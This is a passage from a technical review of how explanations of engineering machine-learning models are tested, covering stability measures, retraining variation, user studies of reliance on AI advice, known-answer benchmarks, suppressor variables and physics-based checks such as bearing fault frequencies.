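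Most published uses of the test involve images with thousands of pixels, and the correlation is harder to interpret for small engineering models. Three inputs can be ranked in only six orders, and half of these have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the original ranking, so an unrelated ranking would look suspicious half the time. The tester would need many randomisations and many records to get a meaningful average.

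Exact contributions can also produce high correlations. In a linear model, an input's exact contribution grows with its distance from the reference, and in the example cement is 120 kg from the first reference while plasticiser is only 5 kg away. If the tester draws both coefficients at random from the same range, cement will usually still rank first by size, even though the contributions are exact before and after the draw. Putting the inputs on a common scale before training reduces this effect, but an input with an extreme value will still tend to rank high under any parameters.

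Passing the check is only weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model, because a method that scrambled the parameters into a list of numbers would also pass. The check is useful for exposing explanations that look right for the wrong reason. Wang and Wang altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, until an untrained network classified 99.96% of them correctly. A trained network classified 72% of the original photographs correctly. Grad-CAM maps neatly covered the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. A reviewer who judged by appearance would have blamed Grad-CAM, though the maps may have described the untrained network accurately.

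## Measuring stability, simplicity and usefulness to engineers

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help an engineer. It may change when a sensor reading shifts by less than the sensor's error, or list forty inputs when the engineer has time to consider only two. Researchers can calculate how stable and how simple an explanation is, but they have to run experiments with people to find out whether it improves decisions.

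### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a quantity from calculus that limits how fast a function can change. If Φ(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, the measure is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

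where the double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The tester considers every input within a distance ε of the original and reports the largest ratio. Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and call the result maximum sensitivity:

$$S(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|$$

Lower values are better for both measures. Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, whereas the ratio can grow without limit for networks with discontinuous gradients.

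In the invented concrete model, cement, age and plasticiser contribute 12, 6 and 2 MPa. Suppose a tester scales every input from 0 to 1 and lowers the cement content by 0.02, and the attributions change to 9, 9 and 2 MPa. The explanation has changed by √(3² + 3² + 0²) = 4.24 MPa, so the ratio of this change to the change in input is 4.24/0.02 = 212. Both sets of attributions add up to 20 MPa, so the predicted strength has not changed, but cement and age now rank equally.

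Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that no value of the ratio is ideal and use it only to compare methods. The ratio also depends on how the tester scales the inputs. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers 500 kg of cement, the step of 0.02 is 10 kg and the ratio becomes 0.42 MPa per kilogram. An engineer could instead base a limit on measurement error. If a concrete plant weighs cement to within 10 kg, weighing error alone can change whether the explanation ranks cement or age first.

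Finding the largest ratio takes a search, and each step requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 steps per record for fast methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP. A short search can underestimate the largest ratio but cannot overestimate it, so a laboratory that searches less will tend to report better stability. For inputs such as categories, which cannot change by a small amount, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only real records that lie close together. This also avoids giving the model impossible concrete mixes, though a small data set may contain few close neighbours.

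Other authors turn the change into a score on which higher is better. Nanduri and colleagues divide the average change in the SHAP values by their average size and subtract the result from 1. They found their power-system fault detectors stable and a neural network for energy data less so. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change. For the single change in the concrete example, the four measures give very different numbers:

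| Measure | Value for the concrete example | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 212 MPa per unit of scaled input | Lower |
| Maximum sensitivity | 4.24 MPa | Lower |
| Stability as defined by Nanduri and colleagues | 0.69 | Higher |
| Explanation Reliability Index | 0.19 | Higher |

The last of these depends on the unit of the output. If the engineer expresses strength in gigapascals, Δ falls to 0.00424 and the index rises to 0.996, although the model and the explanation have not changed. A requirement based on this index would have to specify the unit or call for the attributions to be rescaled first.

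### Perfect stability without information

An explainer that returns 12, 6 and 2 for every mix gets the best possible scores, 0 on the first two measures and 1 on the other two, but its output gives no information about any particular mix. Yeh and colleagues pointed this out when they proposed maximum sensitivity.

Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explainer. It scored 1.00 for stability over time, against 0.21 for a real gradient-based method. They also measured usefulness by how well a simple model could predict from only the top-ranked inputs. The model accounted for 87% of the variation when it used the gradient method's inputs, and none when it used the constant explainer's. MCIR, the method they rate most highly, has zero change by construction, so its perfect stability score is not evidence in its favour either.

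Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that a stability test needs a partner. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. In symbols, if d′ measures the distance between two cases and d the distance between their explanations, the requirements are

$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\Rightarrow d(\Phi_i,\Phi_j)<\delta,\qquad d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\Rightarrow d(\Phi_i,\Phi_j)>\delta'$$

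The constant explainer passes the first test but fails the second. Because two different cases can occasionally deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of the second test, which requires only that such matches be rare. To apply both tests to a vibration monitor, a tester could compare two recordings of the same bearing made a minute apart, then compare a recording of a damaged bearing with one of a damaged gear. The tester still has to choose all four limits. Passing both tests doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explainer that described the machine and ignored the model would also pass.

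### When the model itself is unstable

Exact Shapley values can jump from (12, 6, 2) to (9, 9, 2), so the jump does not necessarily indicate a defect in the explainer. Suppose the model has learnt a step that affects only young concrete. At the young age used in the reference mix, raising cement from the reference amount adds 12 MPa if the new amount is above a threshold and 6 MPa if it is just below. Raising age alone to the mix's actual age adds 6 MPa in both cases. There is no step at that age, so raising cement and age together adds 18 MPa on either side of the threshold.

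Just below the threshold, cement therefore adds 6 MPa if it comes first and 12 MPa if it comes second, an average of 9 MPa. The same is true of age. Plasticiser still adds 2 MPa, and the prediction is still 50 MPa. The calculation involves no sampling or approximation, so the instability comes from the model, and an explanation that stayed at (12, 6, 2) would have been wrong.

SHAP values can therefore vary even where the prediction is steady. However, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that steady SHAP values do guarantee a steady prediction, because the SHAP values and the average output add up to the prediction. If each of three SHAP values stays within 0.5 MPa of its starting point throughout a region, the prediction cannot move by more than 1.5 MPa there. In one of the paper's examples, a model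 of heart disease, the SHAP value for age was positive for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, even among people of nearly the same age. The proposed remedy is a card that accompanies each explanation and shows how the SHAP values vary among similar cases.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but unstable ones for a small neural network. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. They argue that whether an explanation should follow the model this closely depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see all its quirks, while someone studying the physical system may prefer a more stable explanation that omits them.

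Averaging gives a steadier explanation. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, a 2021 paper, proves that the Lipschitz constant of the result is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise. A steeper model therefore needs more noise for the same guarantee. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can also improve faithfulness. On handwritten digits, it cut the maximum sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, it reduced infidelity slightly and left sensitivity at 1.15. But near the threshold in the concrete model, averaging equally over mixes on both sides would give (10.5, 7.5, 2), which is wrong for mixes on either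 side.

### Random seeds and retraining

An explanation can also change while the input stays the same. SHAP software usually draws random samples, so two runs on one model may give different explanations. Training is random too, so a second run on the same data may produce an equally accurate model that relies on different input variables.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate the two sources with two random seeds. One seed controls training, and the other controls which 100 training records serve as the reference input. They hold one seed fixed, run the process with five values of the other, and compare all ten pairs of explanations for each record. One of their measures is the overlap between the top-ranked inputs:

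$$J=\frac{\text{number of inputs in both lists}}{\text{number of inputs in either list}}$$

If one run ranked temperature, fine aggregate and superplasticiser highest and another ranked temperature, fine aggregate and cement highest, the lists would share two of the four inputs that appear in either list, an overlap of 0.5.

A difference between two explanations counted as large if it exceeded the differences between artificial explanations that had been disturbed at random. Measured by straight-line distance, almost no pair of SHAP explanations differed this much. Measured by the top three inputs, 24% to 49% of pairs did for one type of neural network, depending on the data set. On a set of 45,000 credit records, even the highest-ranked input differed in 43% of pairs. Straight-line distance misses such changes because inputs with nearly equal attributions can swap ranks when their values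 barely change. If the two largest contributions, 6.1 and 6.0 MPa, trade values, the explanation moves by only 0.14 MPa, but the input reported as the main cause of the prediction changes.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on small data sets, with 392 and 988 records, while sampling caused more on sets of about 45,000. The second seed did not control every random draw inside the software, so the two effects were not fully separated. Engineering data sets are often small. The fibre-reinforced concrete study had 1,204 records, much closer to the small sets, so its ranking may depend more on the training run than on SHAP's sampling.

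An engineer can make SHAP repeatable by fixing its seed, but that only hides the variation. Using a fixed summary of the training data as the reference has a similar drawback. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, this greatly reduced the differences between runs because every run shared the same reference. On the credit records, however, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed by more than the yardstick from those based on the full training data, which was the intended reference.

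The choice of measure can also change which model looks most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained six models 20 times each to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface transport. Rankings of all 47 inputs had an average correlation between runs of 0.92 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for two models that combine decision trees. The tree models were the most stable when only the top five inputs were compared, with overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, while one neural network had an overlap of 0.38. Most inputs hardly mattered to the tree models, so the order of those inputs was close to random. Each run also split the data afresh, which changed the training records, the reference and the shipments to be explained, so the figures do not isolate the effect of retraining.

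Correlated inputs make some of this variation unavoidable. If a bearing has two temperature sensors, training may produce a model that relies on sensor A or an equally good one that relies on sensor B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, a stable ranking keeps the same order for both, and a complete ranking does not allow ties. No ranking can meet all three requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved the general result in *The Attribution Impossibility* and verified the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For interchangeable inputs, the order can flip in up to half of all retrainings. They also found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public data sets.

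Their remedy is to train many models and average the attributions. If Δ is the average difference between the attributions of two inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs, the number of models needed is

$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the difference is 1 MPa and the standard deviation is 3 MPa, M is 24.4, so an engineer would train 25 models. Interchangeable inputs are ranked as tied.

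A designer can use an average over 25 models to see which inputs tend to matter for concrete strength. But this average, like remove-and-retrain, does not explain the single frozen model in a product such as the helicopter weight estimator.

### Simplicity and its limits as a measure

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of inputs that an explanation mentions, or the number with attributions above some cut-off. Entropy avoids the cut-off. The tester divides the size of each attribution by the total to get shares pᵢ and computes

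$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one input has the whole share and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n inputs have equal shares. In the concrete example, the attributions 12, 6 and 2 have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.90 out of a possible 1.10. Attributions of 9, 9 and 2 would be slightly more complex, with an entropy of 0.95. The complexity of explanations made of if-then rules is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule, called its length. The rule "If the mix is older than 28 days and contains less than 160 kg of water, the strength is high" has a length of two.

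All of these scores improve when an explanation leaves things out. An attribution of 20, 0 and 0 gives cement all the credit and has an entropy of zero. Removing one input at a time gives it an infidelity of (64 + 36 + 4)/3 = 34.7 MPa², compared with zero for the correct attribution. The most faithful description of a model is the model itself, which is too large to read. Schuster and Boge describe the trade-off as minimising a weighted sum of an explanation's error and its size. The right weight depends on who will read the explanation and why.

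A short explanation is not necessarily clear. A plant operator can use a rule with five conditions on temperatures and pressures, but not a shorter rule with two conditions on an internal signal that nobody can name. A vibration specialist may see a dozen highlighted frequencies as a single familiar pattern, the harmonics of a bearing fault. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment that found no statistically significant difference in performance between users who received a lot of information and users who received little.

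Reading time is closer to what operators care about, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also considers how long an explanation takes to obtain. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) sets reading-time limits for an assistant that proposes the order of take-offs and landings at Alicante airport in Spain. Controllers should absorb the overview of traffic in under 5 seconds, a change of sequence and its main reason in under 10, and the data behind it in under a minute. A log for review after the shift may take up to five minutes. The designers chose to explain an aircraft's place in the sequence with a single short phrase giving the time at which it should use the runway. The limits are design targets that the team discussed with controllers in early sessions, and whether controllers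 meet them in heavy traffic still needs to be measured.

### Tests with people

A person can be satisfied with an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so ratings of trust and understanding, though easy to collect, are not enough to judge it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, a 2025 study, therefore measured four outcomes separately: how accurately people identified the cause of an AI agent's failure at a task, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent and how much mental effort they needed. The study randomly assigned its 70 participants to see explanations or not after the agent had failed.

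One direct test of understanding is to have people predict the model's output. An engineer studies several mixes with their explanations and then estimates what the model will predict for a new mix. The new mix must come without an explanation, because anyone who knows the reference prediction of 30 MPa and sees attributions of 12, 6 and 2 can get the model's output by adding the numbers. Comparing the results with those of a group that saw only the predictions shows how much the explanations contributed.

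Another approach is to plant a fault or quirk in the model and see whether people find it. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog on one half and a caption on the other. They trained one model to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption, then asked 16 people to tell from an explanation which half a model was using. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of two models and four explanation methods. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the explanation that minimises infidelity.

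The result supports infidelity as a measure, but with two reservations. With only 32 answers per method, 88% means 28 correct answers, and the sample is too small to distinguish the other three methods. The winning explanation also had an advantage, because its designers defined it by removing either the left or the right half of the picture, and participants had to choose between the same two halves. An engineer looking for an unknown fault in a chemical plant would not have the possible answers built into the explanation.

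### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In operation, the person at the controls mostly has to decide whether to follow the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Many experiments measure it as the share of decisions in which people accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice, but this share can rise even when people's judgement does not improve.

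*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, measured how appropriately participants relied on advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of data. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% when they saw only the overall advice, 63.1% when they also saw separate advice from each kind of data, 63.9% when they saw explanations instead, and 66.9% with both. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

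Across the experiment, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If the four groups were about equal in size, these figures imply that the advice was correct in roughly 75% of trials, and that people rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored about 75%, more than any of the groups, while catching no errors. A safety engineer therefore needs both rejection rates, because accepting a false "no fault" and stopping a healthy machine have very different consequences.

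The most encouraging evidence for industry comes from inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave domain experts heatmaps marking the parts of an image relevant to the AI's prediction, and found that this improved their performance. Heatmaps suit inspection because an inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. An operator told that compressor work contributed most to a fault alarm cannot check this as quickly.

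Explanations can also fail to protect people from bad advice. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of decisions about tutoring, compared professional tutors with people recruited online. On questions that the AI got wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group without AI, whether the suggestion came alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With the suggestion alone, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and online participants 76%, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. With written reasoning only, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant, so professional experience may offer less protection when the AI gives written reasons for its suggestion.

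The style of explanation also affects how much people agree with a model. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied software that predicts the course of business processes, and recorded people's decisions before and after they saw an explanation. Among people who perceived the model as less accurate, counterfactual explanations raised average agreement with it from 3.16 to 3.48. Lists of important inputs lowered agreement, whether people perceived the model as accurate or not. Designers who want operators to accept more predictions might therefore prefer counterfactuals, but greater agreement with a weak model is a benefit only if people agree with it when it is right.

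*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence in its prediction. Researchers who compare explanations only with a bare prediction may therefore credit them with a benefit that a confidence score would also have provided. Another study it covers, with 60 participants, found that meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the system performed.

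Short experiments may also miss how reliance develops. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises experiments in which people over-relied on AI recommendations more with repeated use, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. People often relied on the AI appropriately in easy decisions but over-relied on it much more in difficult ones, where checking a recommendation takes the most work. The same researchers interviewed professional pilots about AI in the cockpit and found that transparency was not the pilots' main concern.

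## Testing explanations against known answers and physical laws

In a known-answer test, the tester builds the data or the model so that the correct explanation is known beforehand, then compares the explanation being tested with it. Removal tests, stability measures and experiments with people don't include this comparison. Correct explanations are rarely known beforehand for real machines and structures, but engineers can often use physics to predict which inputs should matter and in which direction, and check an explanation against that prediction.

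### Building the test

The beam formula can serve as a starting point. In a rectangular beam of width b and depth h, a bending moment M produces a greatest stress of 6M/(bh²). The tester draws random values of M, b and h for thousands of beams, computes the stress in each, and adds two inputs that have no effect on it, such as a serial number and the thickness of the paint. A model then learns to predict the stress from all five inputs, and the tester computes attributions for new beams. If R is the set of inputs in the formula, a simple score is the share of the attribution that they receive:

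$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

If an explanation attributes 5, −3 and −6 MPa to M, b and h, and 0.5 MPa each to the serial number and the paint, then M, b and h receive 14/15, or 0.93, of the total absolute attribution. Spreading the attribution evenly over all five inputs would give 0.6, so the score should be reported with that baseline.

Researchers who work with sensor recordings usually hide a short pattern in noise. Most have written their own generator for each study. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a shared software package instead. In its example, every series has 100 time steps of random noise. One class also contains a smooth pulse and the other a burst of oscillation, each 30 steps long and at a random position. The package stores the position of every pattern and scores attributions against it. Its measures include the share above, whether the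 highest attribution falls inside the pattern, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

To draw that curve, the tester goes through the time steps from highest to lowest attribution. At each point, precision is the fraction of the steps so far that lie inside the pattern, and recall is the fraction of the pattern found so far. A random ranking gives an area under the curve of about p, the pattern's share of the series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) therefore rescale the area A to (A − p)/(1 − p), so that a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

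### When the model has learnt something else

A low score may come from an attribution method that misdescribes the model, or from one that correctly describes a model that did not learn the formula. Suppose every beam in the training data is one and a half times as deep as it is wide. The stress is then 2.67M/b³, and a model can predict it perfectly without using the depth. A faithful attribution for that model assigns no importance to depth. This lowers the precision-recall area, which counts the missing input as an error, but not the share, which penalises only attribution to the wrong inputs.

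The generator can also leave clues to the class outside the pattern. Suppose both classes contain a sine wave over 60 of 150 time steps, with amplitude 1 in one class and 2 in the other. If the tester then rescales each series to the same overall spread, a routine step, the noise shrinks more in the class with the stronger wave. Its standard deviation would be about 0.75 in that class and 0.91 in the other, so a model could use the supposedly irrelevant stretch to partly tell the classes apart. Baer warns of shortcuts of this kind.

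Baer and colleagues trained two types of network on eight data sets. Their results give little support to testers' common assumption that an accurate model must have learnt the planted pattern. In one data set, the classes differed in how long the signal stayed at a raised level. A network classified every test series correctly, yet its gradients scored only 0.03 for one class and about zero for the other. In another, the classes differed in the height of a pulse, and the gradients of a network with only 72% accuracy scored 0.57 and 0.75. The first network may have used the edges, where the signal jumps, instead of the whole plateau. That would be a sensible way to measure length, and the low scores would then hardly indicate an error in the explanation.

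When an explanation doesn't match the known answer, a tester can narrow down the cause by editing records. If the model relies on the pattern, replacing the noise around it should not change the prediction, but swapping in the other class's pattern should. The tester can also skip training and program the formula itself as the model. Any error in the explanation then comes from the attribution method or the reference input, though success on a one-line formula is little evidence that the method works on a network with millions of parameters.

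### Benchmarks for time series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, objected to scoring attributions against planted patterns, because a model may need only part of a pattern and may use information outside it. They generated data with a known pattern but scored the attributions by removing parts of the input. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a data set modelled on theirs. Each series has 500 time steps of slow sine waves, with two blocks of faster waves added at random places. The network must decide whether the two fast frequencies add up to more than 60, so it needs to find both blocks.

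Turbé and colleagues replaced random stretches of the training series with noise, up to 80% of a series, so that inputs with parts removed would resemble the data the model was trained on. Unlike remove-and-retrain, this needs no second model. But a team has to plan for it before training, so it cannot be used on a finished product.

On the artificial data, the normalised drop in the network's score was as follows. Higher is better.

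| Attribution method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random ranking | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

KernelSHAP, a widely used general-purpose version of SHAP, did about as well as guessing. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the gap is probably because KernelSHAP estimates them poorly when there are so many time steps. The results were similar on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, where Shapley value sampling scored between 0.38 and 0.65 and KernelSHAP between 0.21 and 0.27. Turbé and colleagues also found that the sizes of attributions were less reliable than their order. A time step with 10% of the attribution did not necessarily account for 10% of the predicted score.

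Baer and colleagues scored the same attributions against known answers and with a removal test. Known-answer scores were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, but removal scores were better for the other class in six. For one network that had to tell weak sine waves from strong ones, attributions computed by masking parts of the series had known-answer scores of 0.31 for the weak waves and 0.68 for the strong. When the removal test replaced values with zeros, the scores were 0.56 and 0.23. Across data sets and classes, the average correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Engineers working with real recordings usually have only the removal score, and they cannot conclude from a good one that the attributions mark the fault.

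### Inputs that help without carrying information

Strain gauges respond to heat as well as to load, so engineers often mount a second, unloaded gauge nearby and subtract its reading. Suppose the loaded gauge reads 130 units, of which 100 come from the load and 30 from heat, and the unloaded gauge reads 30. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first gets the load exactly right. Measured from a reference of zero, the attributions are +130 for the loaded gauge and −30 for the unloaded one. But if load and temperature vary independently, the unloaded gauge alone gives no information about the load. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but it helps a model remove a disturbance from another input.

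Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what attribution methods do with one. In their example, the first input is the class, −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second input is noise alone, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best possible linear classifier weights the inputs in the ratio

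$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the uninformative input gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Gradient explanations show the user this weight unchanged. Removal tests do not detect the problem, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. In the strain-gauge example, setting the unloaded gauge to zero changes the estimate from 100 to 130.

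Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. They argue that an attribution should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target, because most intended uses of attributions depend on that association. The problem also affects simple models, such as the strain-gauge model, which is a linear formula with two coefficients.

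This requirement differs from faithfulness. The model does use the unloaded gauge, and a maintenance engineer deciding whether to replace a broken one needs to know that. A benchmark that counts attribution to suppressors such as this gauge as an error will therefore give lower scores to some explanations that describe the model correctly.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built such a benchmark from 64-pixel images, with 100 sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The signal occupied two patches on the left, and a disturbance unrelated to the class covered one of these and a patch on the right. One score was the probability that a random relevant pixel gets a higher attribution than a random irrelevant one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, the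 median stayed around 0.6 for LIME and for permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input at a time. SHAP did moderately well, and the Pattern method came close to 1.

Pattern's attribution is the covariance between an input and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. It assigns zero to the unloaded strain gauge, because temperature does not affect the corrected output. But it would assign a nonzero value to a spare load gauge that the model ignores, because the spare's readings rise and fall with the output. Pattern is therefore good at finding informative sensors, but it does not reliably show which of them a frozen model uses.

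Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used harder problems in *XAI-TRIS*. Their 12 data sets each contain 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a model must recognise T and L shapes, or combinations of them, against one of three backgrounds. One background is smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels vary together, so pixels beside a shape become suppressors. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model, using only images the models classified correctly.

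The attributions were usually worse on smoothed noise than on ordinary noise. A Laplace filter, which finds edges in an image without using the model, beat nearly all the methods on two of the four problems when the noise was smoothed. In one of those two, the shapes stood out strongly from the background, which may have helped the filter. PatternNet, which extends Pattern to neural networks, did well on the linear problem but less well on most of the others. *EXACT* (2024) makes the images available on a benchmarking platform, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines them with brain scans containing artificial lesions, whose shapes are less regular.

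### Attribution and cause

The strain gauge example also shows how much attribution and cause can differ. Changing the recorded reading of the unloaded gauge changes the model's output, but not the load on the structure. Warming both gauges changes both readings, but neither the output nor the load.

Haufe and colleagues make the same point about counterfactual advice, which may recommend a change that alters the prediction but not the thing predicted. Vibration is a result of bearing damage, so a fault detector rightly gives it high attributions. But a stiffer housing that reduces the vibration might stop the alarm while the crack keeps growing. Causes can also be missing from the data. If the laboratories that used more superplasticiser also cured their specimens more carefully, and nobody recorded the curing, a model would attribute some of the effect of the curing to superplasticiser.

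M. Z. Naser, a structural engineer, gave engineers a similar warning in a 2021 guide to explainable AI. Naser argued that neither a correlation nor a good fit to data establishes a cause, and that chasing a good fit can make engineers wrongly believe they have inferred something. To find out whether more superplasticiser strengthens a concrete mix, for example, someone has to vary the amount in the laboratory and hold everything else constant.

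### Signs, units and balances

On real data nobody knows the complete correct explanation, but mechanics and chemistry restrict what it can be. The simplest check concerns direction. Let s be +1 for an input that should raise the output and −1 for one that should lower it, and let x′ be the reference input. An attribution has the expected sign if

$$s\,(x_i-x'_i)\,\phi_i\ge 0$$

and the tester reports the share of records that pass. Extra water weakens concrete, so a mix with 180 kg of water per cubic metre should get a negative attribution for water when the reference has 160 kg. The fibre-reinforced concrete model, in which high temperatures mostly lowered the predicted strength, would pass a check on temperature for most hot specimens.

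A wrong sign is most informative when the Shapley values are exact and use one fixed reference. If the model's output always falls as water increases, whatever the other inputs are, then every term in the Shapley sum has the expected sign, and so does the total. A wrong sign therefore proves that the model breaks the rule somewhere between the reference and the record. If the reference is a random set of training records, some contain more water than the mix and some less, so there is no single expected sign. The rule also fails for mixes with too little water, which are hard to compact and end up weaker.

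Units provide a numerical check. A law of physics has to hold whichever units an engineer uses, and this restricts the gradients of any model that obeys it. For a model f that predicts stress from M, b and h alone, changing the units of force and length leads to

$$M\frac{\partial f}{\partial M}=f,\qquad b\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}+h\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}=-3f$$

A beam 200 mm wide and 300 mm deep under a moment of 18 kN·m has a stress of 6 MPa. Multiplying each gradient of the true formula by its input gives 6, −6 and −12 MPa, and both equations hold. A network with products of 4, −5 and −10 MPa may predict this beam's stress correctly, but it has not learnt a relationship that could be a physical law. The check requires every input that has units. Some useful formulas also fail it. For example, some structural design codes estimate the stiffness of concrete from the square root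 of its strength, using a constant that is correct for only one set of units.

Conservation laws can determine what the attributions should be. If two pumps feed a tank and its level is constant, the outflow equals the sum of the two inflows. When each inflow is 2 kg/s above its reference, the attributions for the outflow should be 2 and 2. If the pumps always run together at equal flow, a model may have learnt to double the second inflow, which gives attributions of 0 and 4. Its predictions are right until one pump stops. The total of 4 is not evidence that the model conserves mass, because SHAP values always add up to the change in prediction from the reference.

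### A bearing check, from shaft speed to score

Rolling bearings allow a more precise test, because a crack in a given place produces impacts at a predictable rate. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) uses this rate as the basis of a score for networks that detect cracks in the outer ring.

The outer ring stands still while the balls roll past, and each ball strikes the crack as it goes by. For n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the standard formula for the impact rate is

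$$f_o=\frac{n}{2}\,f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

where f_r is the number of shaft turns per second and α is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. Take a bearing with eight 7 mm balls on a 28 mm circle and an angle of zero. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the shaft turns 25 times a second, and the fault frequency is 4 × 25 × 0.75 = 75 Hz. At 900 revolutions per minute it is 45 Hz.

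This frequency is hard to see in the raw vibration because each impact makes the machine ring at a much higher frequency, and 75 Hz is only the rate at which the ringing restarts. Specialists therefore compute the envelope, which tracks the vibration's changing strength, and look for peaks in its spectrum at 75 Hz and its multiples. But the networks take the raw vibration as input, so the attributions are for 16,000 separate instants, and a specialist can do little with them.

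Decker and colleagues solved this by putting a conversion step in front of the network. A mathematical operation called the Hilbert transform splits the vibration into its envelope and a phase r, and multiplying the envelope by cos r restores the vibration. If z is the spectrum of the envelope and F⁻¹ turns a spectrum back into a signal, then

$$\tilde f(z)=f\bigl(F^{-1}(z)\cos r\bigr)$$

is the same network with a different input. The tester holds r fixed and computes ordinary attributions for every frequency in z, with no retraining.

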